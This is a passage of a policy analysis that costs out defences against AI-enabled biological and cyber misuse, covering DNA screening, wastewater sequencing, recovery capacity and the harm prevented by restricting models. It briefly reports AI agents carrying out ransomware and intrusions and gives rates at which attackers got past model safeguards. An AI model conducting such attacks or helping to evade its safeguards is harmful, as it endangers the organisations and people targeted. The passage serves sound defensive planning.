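Reviewing flagged orders requires rare skills. Battelle's *What Makes Biosecurity Sequence Screening Difficult?* lists reviewers with doctorates among the costliest parts of a screening programme and points out that irregular orders leave them idle. Suppose a small supplier receives 20 flagged orders a year, which take 60 hours in total to review. At $54 an hour, that time costs $162 per order. If the supplier hires a full-time reviewer at the same rate, the salary comes to about $108,000 a year, or $5,400 per order. Outside firms sell complete screening services, which would let small suppliers share reviewers and avoid most of the extra cost. Battelle sells screening software, so it gains if suppliers find the work daunting.

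Shorter sequences are harder to judge. The 2024 US framework initially set the length to be checked at 200 nucleotides, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. A harmless virus may share a stretch of 50 with a dangerous relative without sharing 200, so a shorter limit is likely to produce more false positives. If a shorter limit doubled the invented company's flagged orders from 1,000 to 2,000, the company would spend another $362,000 a year at the same software price. Even 50 may be too long, since Esvelt warns that a terrorist could order many short pieces from different suppliers and join them. SecureDNA can already screen orders of 30 nucleotides, but someone would still have to review the orders it flagged.

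A laboratory that prints its own DNA on a benchtop machine has no supplier to check each order. Under the new policy, new machines must print only jobs that a verified screener has authorised, apart from limited offline use. Older machines can still be used as before, though the policy encourages manufacturers to buy them back. If a machine with $50,000 of useful life left would have printed another 500 sequences, scrapping it costs $100 per sequence. The social cost is the lost use of a working machine, because the manufacturer's payment to the laboratory is a transfer.

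Leaving out the cases that are expensive to screen can undo much of the benefit of screening the cheap ones. The biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen by 2030, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). Suppose that exactly 80% screen and that nine in ten of those would stop a given dangerous order. An attacker who picks one supplier at random has a 28% chance of getting the DNA. An attacker who tries five has an 81% chance, and one who knows which suppliers don't screen has a chance close to 100%.

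Reporting blocked orders can change this result even if no more suppliers join. If the first blocked order leads to an arrest, the attacker gets no second try and the chance stays at 28%. Secrecy also helps, and Monrad and colleagues want to keep attackers from knowing which suppliers would let an order through. Both measures may cost less than getting the last supplier to join. Neither would stop someone who alters existing DNA instead of ordering it, and Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University says the policy leaves that route open.

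### The price of an earlier alarm

Ordinary sewage tests look for specific known viruses. Metagenomic sequencing reads fragments of all the genetic material in a sample, so it can also find viruses that nobody has seen before. It has to read a lot of fragments because human viruses make up a tiny part of the genetic material in sewage.

The Nucleic Acid Observatory, a research project now called SecureBio Detection, has published models of the cost. Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues, in *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses*, combined infection rates with sequencing data from earlier American studies led by Crits-Christoph, Rothman and Spurbeck. Their central calculation is short:

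reads needed per week = K / (A × c)

A read is one sequenced fragment. K is the number of reads from the virus needed to trigger an alarm, A is the share of all reads that come from the virus in a week when 1% of people catch it, and c is the percentage of people who have been infected by the time of the alarm. Reads from the virus rise in proportion to new infections, so their total depends on the total number of infections.

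For a virus that people shed as they shed SARS-CoV-2, A is about 0.00000024 in the Crits-Christoph data. If the alarm requires 100 reads of the virus, the laboratory needs 100 / 0.00000024, or about 420 million, reads a week to raise it by the time 1% of people have been infected. Raising it by the time 0.01% have been infected takes 42 billion reads a week. Grimm and colleagues priced the laboratory work and sequencing for one site, sampled weekly, at published rates.

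| Type of virus and source of data | Annual cost, alarm at 1% infected | Annual cost, alarm at 0.01% infected |
|---|---|---|
| Norovirus-like, Rothman | $52,200 | $141,000 |
| Norovirus-like, Crits-Christoph | $86,800 | $144,000 |
| Norovirus-like, Spurbeck | $141,000 | $5.91 million |
| SARS-CoV-2-like, Rothman | $271,000 | $7.87 million |
| SARS-CoV-2-like, Crits-Christoph | $144,000 | $1.98 million |
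| SARS-CoV-2-like, Spurbeck | $11.8 million | over $1 billion |

In the Crits-Christoph data for the SARS-CoV-2-like virus, a hundred times as many reads cost only 14 times as much, because larger sequencing machines are cheaper per read and some laboratory costs are fixed. The differences between studies are much larger, because sewers carry different amounts of rainwater and industrial waste and laboratories prepare samples differently. A city would have to run a pilot to learn its own cost.

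The cost of an extra day of warning also rises steeply as detection gets earlier. If infections double every three days, as in the early spread of COVID-19, they take about 20 days to grow from 0.01% to 1% of the population. On the Crits-Christoph figures, detecting the virus at 0.01% instead of 1% costs $1.84 million more a year, or about $92,000 for each day gained. Detecting it three days earlier still, at half as many infections, would take twice the sequencing. Since sequencing is nearly the whole cost at that point, those three days would add almost $2 million a year, or over $600,000 for each day gained.

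Faster laboratories are a cheaper way to gain time. *NAO Cost Estimate* (Rice, 2024) shows that the sequencing needed to meet a given target rises exponentially with the delay between taking a sample and analysing it. If infections double every three days, a seven-day delay multiplies the sequencing needed by about five and a three-day delay doubles it, so cutting the delay from seven days to three would save 60%. SecureBio has a grant from the OpenAI Foundation to show that detection can be fast enough to give meaningful protection.

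The table probably understates what a dependable system would cost. It is based on the expected number of reads, and Rice estimates that a 95% chance of meeting the target would take 1.5 to 3 times as much sequencing. The infected share also covers only people whose sewage reaches the site, so an outbreak elsewhere could grow much larger before being noticed. Fifty sites at $1.98 million each would cost $99 million a year. IFP, an American think tank, has proposed a federal system costing up to $100 million a year.

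Enrichment lowers the cost of detecting known viruses. Before sequencing, a laboratory adds molecular probes that pull out the genetic material of selected viruses. With probes for SARS-CoV-2, the cost of an alarm at 0.01% falls from $1.98 million to $69,100 in the Crits-Christoph data and from $7.87 million to $287,000 in the Rothman data. But a probe has to resemble its target, so these savings may not apply to a new virus, and the probes may make some unexpected pathogens harder to find.

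Nose swabs contain far more of a respiratory virus than sewage does. Grimm and Bradshaw (2024), in *Investigating the Sensitivity of Pooled Swab Sampling for Pathogen Early Detection*, modelled swabs taken from people in public places, mixed together and sequenced as one sample. When 1% of people catch a SARS-CoV-2-like virus in a week, the share of sequencing reads that come from the virus is 20 times as high in a typical sample of 100 swabs as in sewage. With 400 swabs, it is 485 times as high. Larger samples help mainly because they are less likely to miss every infected person, which happens about 31% of the time with 100 swabs and 1% with 400.

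The advantage of swabs over sewage shrinks when the whole system is considered. In one scenario in the Nucleic Acid Observatory's *Simulating Approaches to Metagenomic Pandemic Identification*, swabs were only about twice as sensitive as sewage. The two used different sequencing technologies, which may explain part of the difference. Collecting 400 swabs a week at an assumed $10 each would also cost $208,000 a year before any sequencing, while a single sewage sample covers thousands of people.

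### From an alarm to a response

Early detection helps only if someone acts on it. If infections double every three days, a response that starts 20 days sooner faces about a hundredth as many infections. The extra $1.84 million a year per site is wasted if officials spend those 20 days deciding whether to believe the alarm. A response also requires vaccines, hospital capacity and other measures, which have their own costs.

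Checking alarms takes skilled people, just as checking DNA orders does. As SecureBio processed more data, its software flagged so many reads that its reviewers risked being overwhelmed, so AI models now review them first. Health officials then have to judge what the result means. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *MetaBridge* (2026) argues for spending on tools to help them, and quotes an interviewee who said the technology was ahead of public health's ability to manage it.

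The benefit also depends on how soon doctors would have noticed the disease anyway. *Strategies to Improve Detection of Novel Pandemic Pathogens* (Demarsh, Nascimento de Lima and colleagues, 2026) compared environmental sampling, wearable sensors and monitoring of patients' symptoms. Environmental sampling found outbreaks fastest, followed by the sensors, but both lost their advantage when a disease spread very easily or caused obvious symptoms. An expensive system is therefore most useful against a pathogen that spreads for weeks before people feel ill.

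### How much of the bill is due to AI?

Governments would pay for some screening and early detection even without AI. The *UK Biological Security Strategy implementation report* describes new sewage and clinical sequencing, alongside a pandemic strategy backed by around £1 billion for infectious disease in general. DNA companies were screening orders long before chatbots could discuss virology. Under the EPA's baseline method, the cost due to AI is only what society spends beyond what it would have spent without AI.

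Suppose natural outbreaks alone would justify a detection system that raises an alarm with 1% of the population infected, and the added risk from AI makes it worthwhile to detect outbreaks at 0.01%. On the Crits-Christoph figures, $144,000 of the annual cost per site would then be attributable to natural outbreaks and $1.84 million to AI. If natural outbreaks already justify the more sensitive system, AI adds no cost.

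Baseline spending can change for reasons unrelated to either threat. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) puts US federal support for genomic surveillance at about $155 million in the 2026 financial year and the request for 2027 at $70 million. Suppose Congress accepts that cut and then adds $100 million because of AI. The cost attributed to AI is $100 million if measured against the 2027 request, but only $15 million if measured against 2026 spending, because the other $85 million restores what Congress cut. The 2027 request is the right baseline if the cut would have happened regardless of AI.

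A planner must also count a shared system's benefits against all the threats it addresses. Suppose the more sensitive alarm costs an extra $1.84 million a year and prevents, on average, $1.2 million of harm from natural outbreaks and $1 million from AI-assisted attacks. The benefits exceed the cost only when added together. On the marginal cost curve for defence against AI misuse, this step should appear at $640,000, the cost that remains after subtracting the benefit against natural outbreaks.

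## What do recovery and remaining damage cost?

Some attacks and outbreaks will get past every patch, screen and alarm. After an attack, a hospital with good backups can reopen within days, while one without them may have to rebuild its records from paper. Backups, spare machines, rehearsals and standby factories for new vaccines belong on the cost curve for defence, because someone pays for them whether or not anything goes wrong. The hospital's losses after an attack, including overtime for the staff who restore its systems, are residual loss.

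### Counting the same harm twice

Suppose a hospital has a 10% chance each year of a ransomware attack, in which criminals scramble its files and demand payment. Without backups an attack would cost $20 million. With them it would cost $8 million, including $6 million to restore the systems. (These numbers are invented.)

| Average annual cost | Without backups | With backups |
|---|---|---|
| Backups | $0 | $1.0 million |
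| Loss from attacks | $2.0 million | $0.8 million |
| Total | $2.0 million | $1.8 million |

An analyst might count the restoration work twice, once as a cost of having backups and again as part of the loss from attacks. This adds $0.6 million to the second column, bringing the total to $2.4 million, so the hospital turns down backups that would have saved it $200,000 a year.

Published accounts of real attacks make it easy to count defence spending as damage, or to count the same harm twice. *Who Pays?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists what a data breach cost the credit-reporting company Equifax: $221.5 million in short-term costs, $575 million to $700 million in legal settlements, and at least $1 billion in court-ordered security improvements. These total at least $1.8 billion. But the improvements protect against future attacks, so whatever they add to Equifax's normal security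 spending belongs on the defence curve. The settlements partly compensate people for harm, so a planner who has already counted that harm should not add the compensation.

Ransoms are harder to classify. The $4.4 million that Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, paid hackers in 2021 was strictly a transfer. But most planners would give no weight to the hackers' gain, so they would count the payment as a loss. The money may also fund the next attack.

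### Two expensive attacks

In late August 2025, hackers broke into the British carmaker Jaguar Land Rover. Its three main UK plants, which normally make about 1,000 vehicles a day, stopped production for at least five weeks. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a non-profit organisation that rates the severity of cyberattacks, estimated the cost to the UK at £1.9 billion. ITPro gives the estimate's range as £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion, excluding any ransom.

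Computer Weekly's *UK Cyber Monitoring Centre plans expansion in US* reports that four to six people, led by two actuaries, worked full time on the Centre's estimate for over a month. JLR could not comment, so they relied on public data and conversations with its suppliers. Five outside experts then tested the result in a half-day workshop. The estimate includes business interruption, incident response, rebuilding computer systems and disruption to suppliers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *JLR Hack UK's Costliest Ever, Hitting Economy with £1.9bn Loss*. These costs all arise after the attack, so the whole estimate is residual loss, apart from any rebuilding that left JLR with better security than before.

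JLR bears more than half of the loss, and some 5,000 other businesses share the rest, according to Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *JLR Cyberattack*. Most of the total is lost production, which is harder to value than a repair bill because a customer who waits still gets the same car a few months later. If the customer buys a German car instead, the UK loses the sale, but the world loses much less.

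The same caution applies to the lost sales that companies report. *Grocery Giant Ahold Delhaize Estimates Financial Toll of October Cyberattack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the grocery group expects the attack to cut its fourth-quarter sales by €200 million to €250 million. Most of its customers presumably bought their food elsewhere, so the social cost is probably far smaller.

The other well-documented case is the February 2024 attack on Change Healthcare, a unit of UnitedHealth Group that handles payments between American insurers and healthcare providers. UnitedHealth at first expected the attack to cost more than $1 billion. By October it had raised its estimate to nearly $2.9 billion. Becker's Hospital Review's *The financial toll of the Change Healthcare hack* puts the total for the year at $3.09 billion, made up of $2.2 billion for the direct response and $867 million for business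 disruption. An early estimate may therefore be much too low even when the victim makes it with full access to its own accounts.

UnitedHealth also lent $9.03 billion to healthcare providers that were short of cash, and they had repaid $4.5 billion by the end of the year. These loans are transfers rather than costs, and including them would nearly quadruple the total. UnitedHealth's total also leaves out losses the company did not bear, such as those of patients whose care was delayed. Because the JLR estimate covers a supply chain and the Change Healthcare figure covers one company, comparing them would reveal little about which attack did more harm. *A Category Three Cyber Hurricane* (Leiserson, 2025) argues that independent assessments like the Centre's could make such comparisons possible, although the Centre still has to check its first estimates against later data.

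### What AI adds to the losses

Both attacks happened before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. They indicate how much one attack can cost, but not how much AI contributes. AI's role is clearer in several attacks from 2026:

- Switzerland confirmed its first five attacks using AI agents. Four succeeded, two of them against operators of critical infrastructure, as reported in The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026).
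- The security company Sysdig documented a ransomware attack that an AI agent carried out from start to finish. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent ran a full ransomware attack solo, Sysdig says*, reports that the agent encrypted 1,342 configuration items in a company's database.
- A criminal group combined human and AI work to steal financial data from a group of British schools in September, according to Coker (2026), in *3AM Ransomware Used Human-AI Hybrid Tactics in UK School Estate Compromise*.

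Even a full account of the losses in these cases would not show how much AI added to them, because that depends on what the attackers would have done without it. Sysdig's agent, for example, got in through a flaw that was already public, so a competent human might have done the same.

IBM's 2026 figures, reported in ICT Business' *Spectrum Scarcity Threatens Global 6G Gains*, put the average cost of an AI-enabled breach at $6 million, compared with $4.99 million for all breaches. The gap of about $1 million shouldn't be read as the effect of AI, because attackers may use AI more often against large companies, whose breaches would be expensive anyway. IBM also sells security products, so it has an interest in high estimates. The comparison leaves out any increase in the number of attacks, which may be AI's main effect.

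Evidence on the number of attacks is mixed. On 3 November 2026, British officials said that experts had not yet seen exploitation of software flaws rise in line with their discovery (Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). By the end of the month, BNN Bloomberg's *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026) described more attacks than the firms that help victims recover could handle. The officials may have been using data from before the surge. The two accounts also measure different things, since an attacker can use AI to impersonate an employee without exploiting a software flaw.

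### Paying for spare capacity

One of those firms, Sygnia, reached full capacity on 29 October. The News International's *Cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026) reports that Sygnia had received calls at the same time from an Asian client, an American ransomware victim, a cryptocurrency company and several European businesses.

A recovery firm that can handle a surge must pay staff who are idle the rest of the time. Suppose a firm has ten teams, each incident occupies one team for a month, and incidents arrive independently at an average of five a month. The firm must turn someone away in about 1.4% of months, when more than ten incidents arrive. If the average doubles to ten, it turns someone away in 42% of months. It would need 17 teams to bring that back to 1.4%. At $600,000 per team, the seven extra teams would cost $4.2 million a year.

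If attackers use the same new flaw against many companies at once, incidents no longer arrive independently, and even 17 teams may be too few. Recovery teams also help after faulty updates, so only part of their cost counts as defence against misuse, as with early detection of outbreaks.

### Why national totals are weak

Many national estimates of the harm from cybercrime come from surveys, and Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys*, show how a single answer can dominate the result. Suppose researchers survey 1,000 people in a country of 200 million adults, so that each dollar of reported loss adds $200,000 to the national estimate. Twenty of the respondents are victims, of whom nineteen lost $500 each and one lost $5,000.

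| Reported losses | National estimate |
|---|---|
| All 20 victims answer correctly | $2.9 billion |
| The largest victim writes $50,000 instead of $5,000 | $11.9 billion |
| The other 19 victims forget their losses entirely | $1.0 billion |

Errors in survey answers tend to push the estimated total up, because nobody can report a loss below zero. In a hypothetical survey, one extra zero in an answer adds $9 billion to the total, while nineteen people forgetting all their losses removes only $1.9 billion. The US Federal Trade Commission discarded two answers from its 2006 survey that would have added $37.3 billion and roughly tripled its estimate. Its published estimates for identity theft were $47 billion in 2004, $15.6 billion in 2006 and $54 billion in 2008.

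A survey's results also depend on who answers. If victims are five times as likely as other people to reply, the survey will overstate the share of victims about fivefold. Florêncio and Herley conclude that the surveys they examined cannot be trusted at all.

A survey can also miss the largest losses. If researchers picked 1,000 firms at random from five million, they would have a 1 in 5,000 chance of picking JLR. If they did, they would multiply its loss of about £1 billion by 5,000 to scale up from the sample and get £5 trillion, more than the UK produces in a year. It is better to investigate the largest incidents one by one, as the Cyber Monitoring Centre does, and survey only the rest.

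Totals based on reports to the authorities avoid this multiplication but are also unstable. Direct losses reported to New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) fell 75% in the last quarter of 2025, to NZ$3.2 million (NCSC, *Quarter Four Cyber Security Insights 2025*). A few large cases in the previous quarter could explain a drop that large. Some harms have no official total. A British MP asked ministers what incidents linked to the Kremlin had cost the economy, and they had no estimates.

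Estimates can also mislead by mixing categories. *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (Anderson et al., 2012) separates criminals' revenue, victims' direct losses, indirect losses and the cost of defence, which can differ enormously. The owners of a network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 earned about $2.7 million, while the world probably spent over $1 billion on preventing spam. A headline about "the cost of spam" could use either figure. Of these categories, only the losses measure how much harm remains, and adding criminals' revenue to them would count stolen money twice.

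### Faster vaccines and stockpiles

In biology, recovery capacity includes vaccine factories and stores of protective equipment. In *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics*, Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2023) costed a programme that could produce enough vaccine for 70% of the world's population within six months. It would cost $60 billion at the start and $5 billion a year afterwards, or $110 billion over ten years. That is about $20 for each person it could vaccinate. They estimated that the benefits would exceed the costs by more than $400 billion. Their calculation is based on past natural pandemics, so if governments accepted it, none of the programme's cost would be attributable to AI.

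Infections that double every three days would grow from 0.01% of the population to nearly everyone in about 40 days if nothing slowed them. To have people left to protect after six months, a country would have to lengthen the doubling time to about two weeks or more. Respirators and other measures can slow the spread that much, so stockpiles may make vaccine factories more valuable.

Congress gave the US Strategic National Stockpile, which holds vaccines, drugs and equipment for many kinds of emergency, $980 million for the 2024 financial year. A narrower stockpile could be much cheaper. Suppose a government buys reusable respirators for 50 million essential workers at $30 each, replaces them every ten years and pays $1 a year each to store them. The annual cost is $200 million. If a severe pandemic has a 2% chance of starting in any year, the government spends an average of $10 billion per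 pandemic, or $200 per worker. The stockpile is worth buying if each respirator prevents more than $200 of harm in a pandemic.

### Losses nobody has seen

That last calculation depends on an assumed 2% chance. Cybersecurity estimates have the same problem to a lesser degree. The UK government's *The Value of Resilience* (2026) gives the consultancy KPMG's estimates of annual ransomware losses at financial firms.

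| Annual revenue | Average loss | Median loss | Loss exceeded in 1 year out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under £1 billion | £1.5 million | £0 | £35 million |
| £1 billion to £10 billion | £9.8 million | £0 | £232 million |
| £10 billion to £100 billion | £22.3 million | £0 | £466 million |

For the largest firms, the worst 1% of years contribute at least £4.66 million to the average annual loss, which is over a fifth of it. A firm that looks back over ten years has a 90% chance of finding no such year. KPMG addresses this problem by combining many firms' records in a database of more than 150,000 loss events, but nobody can do that for a catastrophe that affects the whole world at once.

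Imagine an engineered pandemic that would do $10 trillion of harm.

| Annual chance | Average annual loss | Chance of 80 years without one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $100 billion | 45% |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10 billion | 92% |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1 billion | 99% |

The lowest and highest estimates of the chance of such a pandemic imply average losses that differ by a factor of 100, but eighty years without one are only about twice as likely under the lowest estimate as under the highest. The historical record is therefore a weak guide to which estimate is right, and it is even weaker if AI has made such a pandemic easier to cause. The size of the harm is also uncertain. If a pandemic ten times as bad is one-tenth as likely, it adds just as much to the average loss, so the average depends on how large a disaster the analyst includes.

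Recovery spending also cannot undo every loss. The agent in Sysdig's case never saved the key needed to decrypt the files, so paying the ransom would not have recovered them, and only a copy made beforehand could have helped. The British schools could not have made stolen financial data private again, even with a perfect backup. A vaccine cannot help people who have already died of a disease, and a pandemic that killed enough of the people who make vaccines or run power stations could destroy the capacity to recover. Planners can only make such harm less likely or stop it from spreading.

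## How much harm does each step of restriction or defence prevent?

To compare the cost of a stricter filter with that of a faster patch, a planner must divide each by the harm it prevents. In the invented biology example, raising the share of misuse a filter blocks from 95% to 99% cost $100,000 per percentage point. If half of the people it blocks get the same help elsewhere, each percentage point of misuse prevented costs $200,000. Both curves therefore depend on estimates of the harm prevented, which are harder to obtain than estimates of cost.

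Counting blocked requests overstates a filter's effect, because attackers can try again. An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. If the attempts are independent, a filter with that failure rate blocks about 93% of attempts but stops only about half of the attackers who try ten times.

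Counting successful bypasses can overstate harm. Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, ran 225 automated attacks on Claude Sonnet 4, and an AI judge rated 40% of them successful. A researcher who read those responses found no usable harmful content in any of them. For GPT-4o, the judge's figure was 61% and the researcher's was 46%, so the size of the error depends on the model.

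### Substitutes from open-weight models

The harm a restriction prevents depends on how soon attackers can get an adequate substitute. Open-weight models are an obvious source, because their developers can't withdraw them or watch how people use them.

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that leading open-weight models scored about as well on cyberattack tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. On 70 short tasks that test particular skills, GLM-5.2, released in June, matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February. On simulated company networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack step by step, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5 from the previous November. Through most of 2025 AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI)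 also judged GLM-5.2's cyber abilities similar to those of Opus 4.6.

AISI treats the result from the simulated networks as weaker evidence because it had fewer of them. The networks also had no defenders watching for an intruder. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so their true lag may be slightly shorter. Most importantly, it cautions that the estimate can't be used to predict whether open models will repeat the jump in ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

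GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August, came close to repeating it. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that the model could build complete exploits without human help, as Mythos Preview could, and that simple techniques defeated its safeguards in 64% to 100% of tests. They work at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has an interest in showing that its own restrictions mattered. But the research organisation Epoch AI also places GLM-5.3 close to Mythos Preview on a cyber score that combines several tests. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report these scores in *The Epoch Brief* and warn that some are based on only a few tests.

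| Model | Released in 2026 | Cyber score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | March | 157 |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | August | 160 |
| GPT-5.5 | April | 162 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | 165 |

Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a lag near the top of AISI's range. This seems to be partly because Epoch counts back from October, when it published the comparison. The lag is shorter when measured between release dates. GLM-5.3 came out five months after GPT-5.4, which it beat, and four months after GPT-5.5, which it didn't quite match.

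The lag also depends on the task. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model from July, completed a 32-step attack on one of AISI's simulated networks in one of ten attempts, only three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model never took full control of a target in 41 tests of exploit writing, whereas the best closed models did so in about 20. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular, a record for an open model. Closed models have also improved. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models, with their safeguards switched off, broke into a better-defended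 network in every completed run. Restricting the newest models may therefore still withhold capabilities that no open model offers.

If an equally useful open model arrives a few months after a model is restricted, the restriction can prevent only the harm that would have occurred in those months. Suppose free access to the restricted model would lead to $100 million of harm from misuse a month, and the open model arrives after five months. The restriction then prevents at most $500 million of harm, even if the developer keeps it in place for years. The benefits lost to the restriction also shrink once the open model arrives, so most of the harm prevented and much of the cost come early.

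The substitute model may also be cheaper. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $15.17 per task for Opus 4.6 and an estimated $6.12 for GLM-5.2. An attacker with good tools may not need a strong model. Riegler and colleagues planted nine flaws in a program, and a system that combined a very small model with hand-made tools found them all. Without the tools, the same model could not prove any of the nine by crashing the program. Most casual attackers could not build those tools, however.

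### Who has to wait?

Withholding a model delays only people who lack an adequate substitute, as Commey argues, so the effect has to be estimated separately for each kind of attacker. In Commey's model, an attacker finds a substitute at a constant rate of λ per year, so the average wait is 1/λ years. The model discounts later harm at a rate of ρ per year.

Consider an attacker who does harm at a steady rate h once equipped. With immediate access, the total discounted harm is h/ρ. If the attacker has to wait for a substitute, the total is multiplied by λ/(λ + ρ). The restriction therefore prevents the remaining share:

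share of harm prevented = ρ / (ρ + λ)

This table uses Commey's illustrative discount rate of 0.35.

| Average wait for a substitute | λ | Share of harm prevented |
|---|---|---|
| None (already has one) | – | 0% |
| 5 months | 2.4 | 13% |
| 1.05 years (Commey's baseline) | 0.95 | 27% |
| 5 years | 0.2 | 64% |
| Never finds one | 0 | 100% |

A discount rate of 0.35 is high for public policy. At 0.05, a five-month wait prevents only 2% of the harm, because five months is a small part of a long future. The wait may still be worthwhile if the harm is large, or if defenders use the time to make permanent fixes.

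Attackers usually have several routes to a substitute, and in Commey's model the rates of these routes add up. Someone who would wait an average of two years to steal a model's weights, or one year for a foreign release, has a combined rate of 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 per year and an average wait of eight months. Perfect security against theft would lengthen the average wait to only twelve months. Closing one route prevents much more harm if the others are already closed.

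Commey shows that, under simple assumptions, the case for release always gets stronger as sophisticated attackers find substitutes faster. Above some rate, release may become better than control, but if release would lead to enough casual misuse or permanent harm, control is better however quickly these attackers find substitutes. The argument reverses when defenders are the ones who find substitutes quickly. In one of Commey's examples, 82% of attackers and 22% of defenders would still lack a substitute after a year of restriction, so release would add 3.7 times as much capability to attackers as to defenders.

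Restriction can still be worthwhile mainly because of casual misusers, who have few other routes to the capability. Suppose skilled groups and casual misusers would each do $10 million of harm a year with a new model, and that skilled groups wait five months on average and casual misusers five years. By the formula, restriction prevents 13% of the harm from skilled groups and 64% of that from casual misusers, so more than four-fifths of its benefit comes from stopping casual misusers. For the same reason, default safeguards on an open-weight model have some value even though an expert can remove them. But the journalist who found a WordPress flaw in six hours with free models had no coding experience, so casual misusers may hardly have to wait for help with easy tasks.

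### The odds of a useful head start

A defender-first window prevents harm only if defenders finish their work before attackers find a substitute and before the model becomes public. Commey gives the probability of this as

μ/(μ + λ) · (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here μ is the rate at which the selected defenders put protection in place, so they take 1/μ years on average. λ is again the rate at which attackers find a substitute, and τ is the length of the window in years. The first factor is the chance that defenders would finish before attackers if there were no time limit. The second is the chance that either side finishes before the window closes.

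Suppose defenders need two years on average (μ = 0.5), attackers need three months (λ = 4) and the window is one year (τ = 1). The first factor is 0.5/4.5, or 0.111, and the second is 1 − e^(−4.5), or 0.989, so the chance of success is 11%. Extending the window would hardly help, because even an endless one would succeed only one time in nine. If the defenders worked as fast as the attackers (μ = 4), a one-year window would succeed about half the time. In this example, money spent on faster patching would do far more than a longer restriction.

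Defenders can be this slow in practice. Between May and November 2026, open-source maintainers released about 23 patches a week from an average backlog of about 3,000 of Anthropic's reports, or about 0.4 of the backlog a year. At that rate, if attackers wait five months on average for a substitute and the window lasts six months, the formula again gives 11%. The calculation leaves out the partners' repairs to their own software, which would raise the figure, and the time users take to install patches, which would lower it.

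A short window may not give defenders enough time, even when they work quickly. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners used the model. At Commey's baseline rates (μ = 2.5, λ = 0.95), the chance of success is 9% with a two-week window and 70% with a one-year window. The formula treats protection as either finished or not, but partners who repaired their most exposed systems in those two weeks would have prevented some harm.

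### Novices in the laboratory

In biology, the casual misuser is a novice who wants to make a pathogen but lacks the skills. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested how much AI helps novices in a real laboratory, on tasks that together resembled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The study randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. This is a good comparison for estimating the effect of a restriction, because someone who loses access to a model still has the internet.

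Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core set of tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the other group. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%, but none of the differences was statistically significant. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

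The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but it can't rule out a smaller effect. So few people finished that a rough 95% interval for the difference in completion rates runs from nine percentage points lower with AI to six points higher. AI could have nearly doubled the completion rate without the trial detecting it. An increase that large would matter a great deal if even one additional success could start an epidemic.

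The result is even weaker evidence about later models, because the trial took place in the summer of 2025 and a newer model might be better at spotting a novice's mistake from a photograph or a vague description. The trial also doesn't show how much AI helps trained biologists, who can already do the laboratory work and might want help only with design. Repeating it with current models and including some participants with laboratory experience would show whether the harm prevented by restriction is growing.

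### Forecasts of what safeguards achieve

Nobody can run a trial to test whether safeguards prevent epidemics, so the available estimates come from expert judgement. For *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity to estimate the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people.

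| Scenario | Median estimate of annual chance |
|---|---|
| Without the AI advances in question | 0.3% |
| AI matches top virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving | 1.5% |
| The same AI, with model safeguards and mandatory DNA screening | 0.4% |

On these figures, safeguards and screening together remove 1.1 of the 1.2 percentage points that AI adds. If a planner values a life at $10 million, an epidemic with 100,000 deaths costs $1 trillion, and the two measures prevent an average of $11 billion of harm a year. Even if the experts overestimated the effect tenfold, the measures would still prevent $1.1 billion of harm a year, which equals the cost of screening 220 million DNA orders at the $5 average in the earlier example.

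The combined estimate is less useful for choosing between the two measures, because the value of each depends on whether the other is already in place. Suppose screening alone would lower the chance to 0.7% and safeguards alone to 0.8% (both figures are invented). Screening would then remove 0.8 percentage points if it came first, but only 0.4 if safeguards were already in place. Adding the separate effects of the two measures would give a reduction of 1.5 points, which is more than AI had added to the chance.

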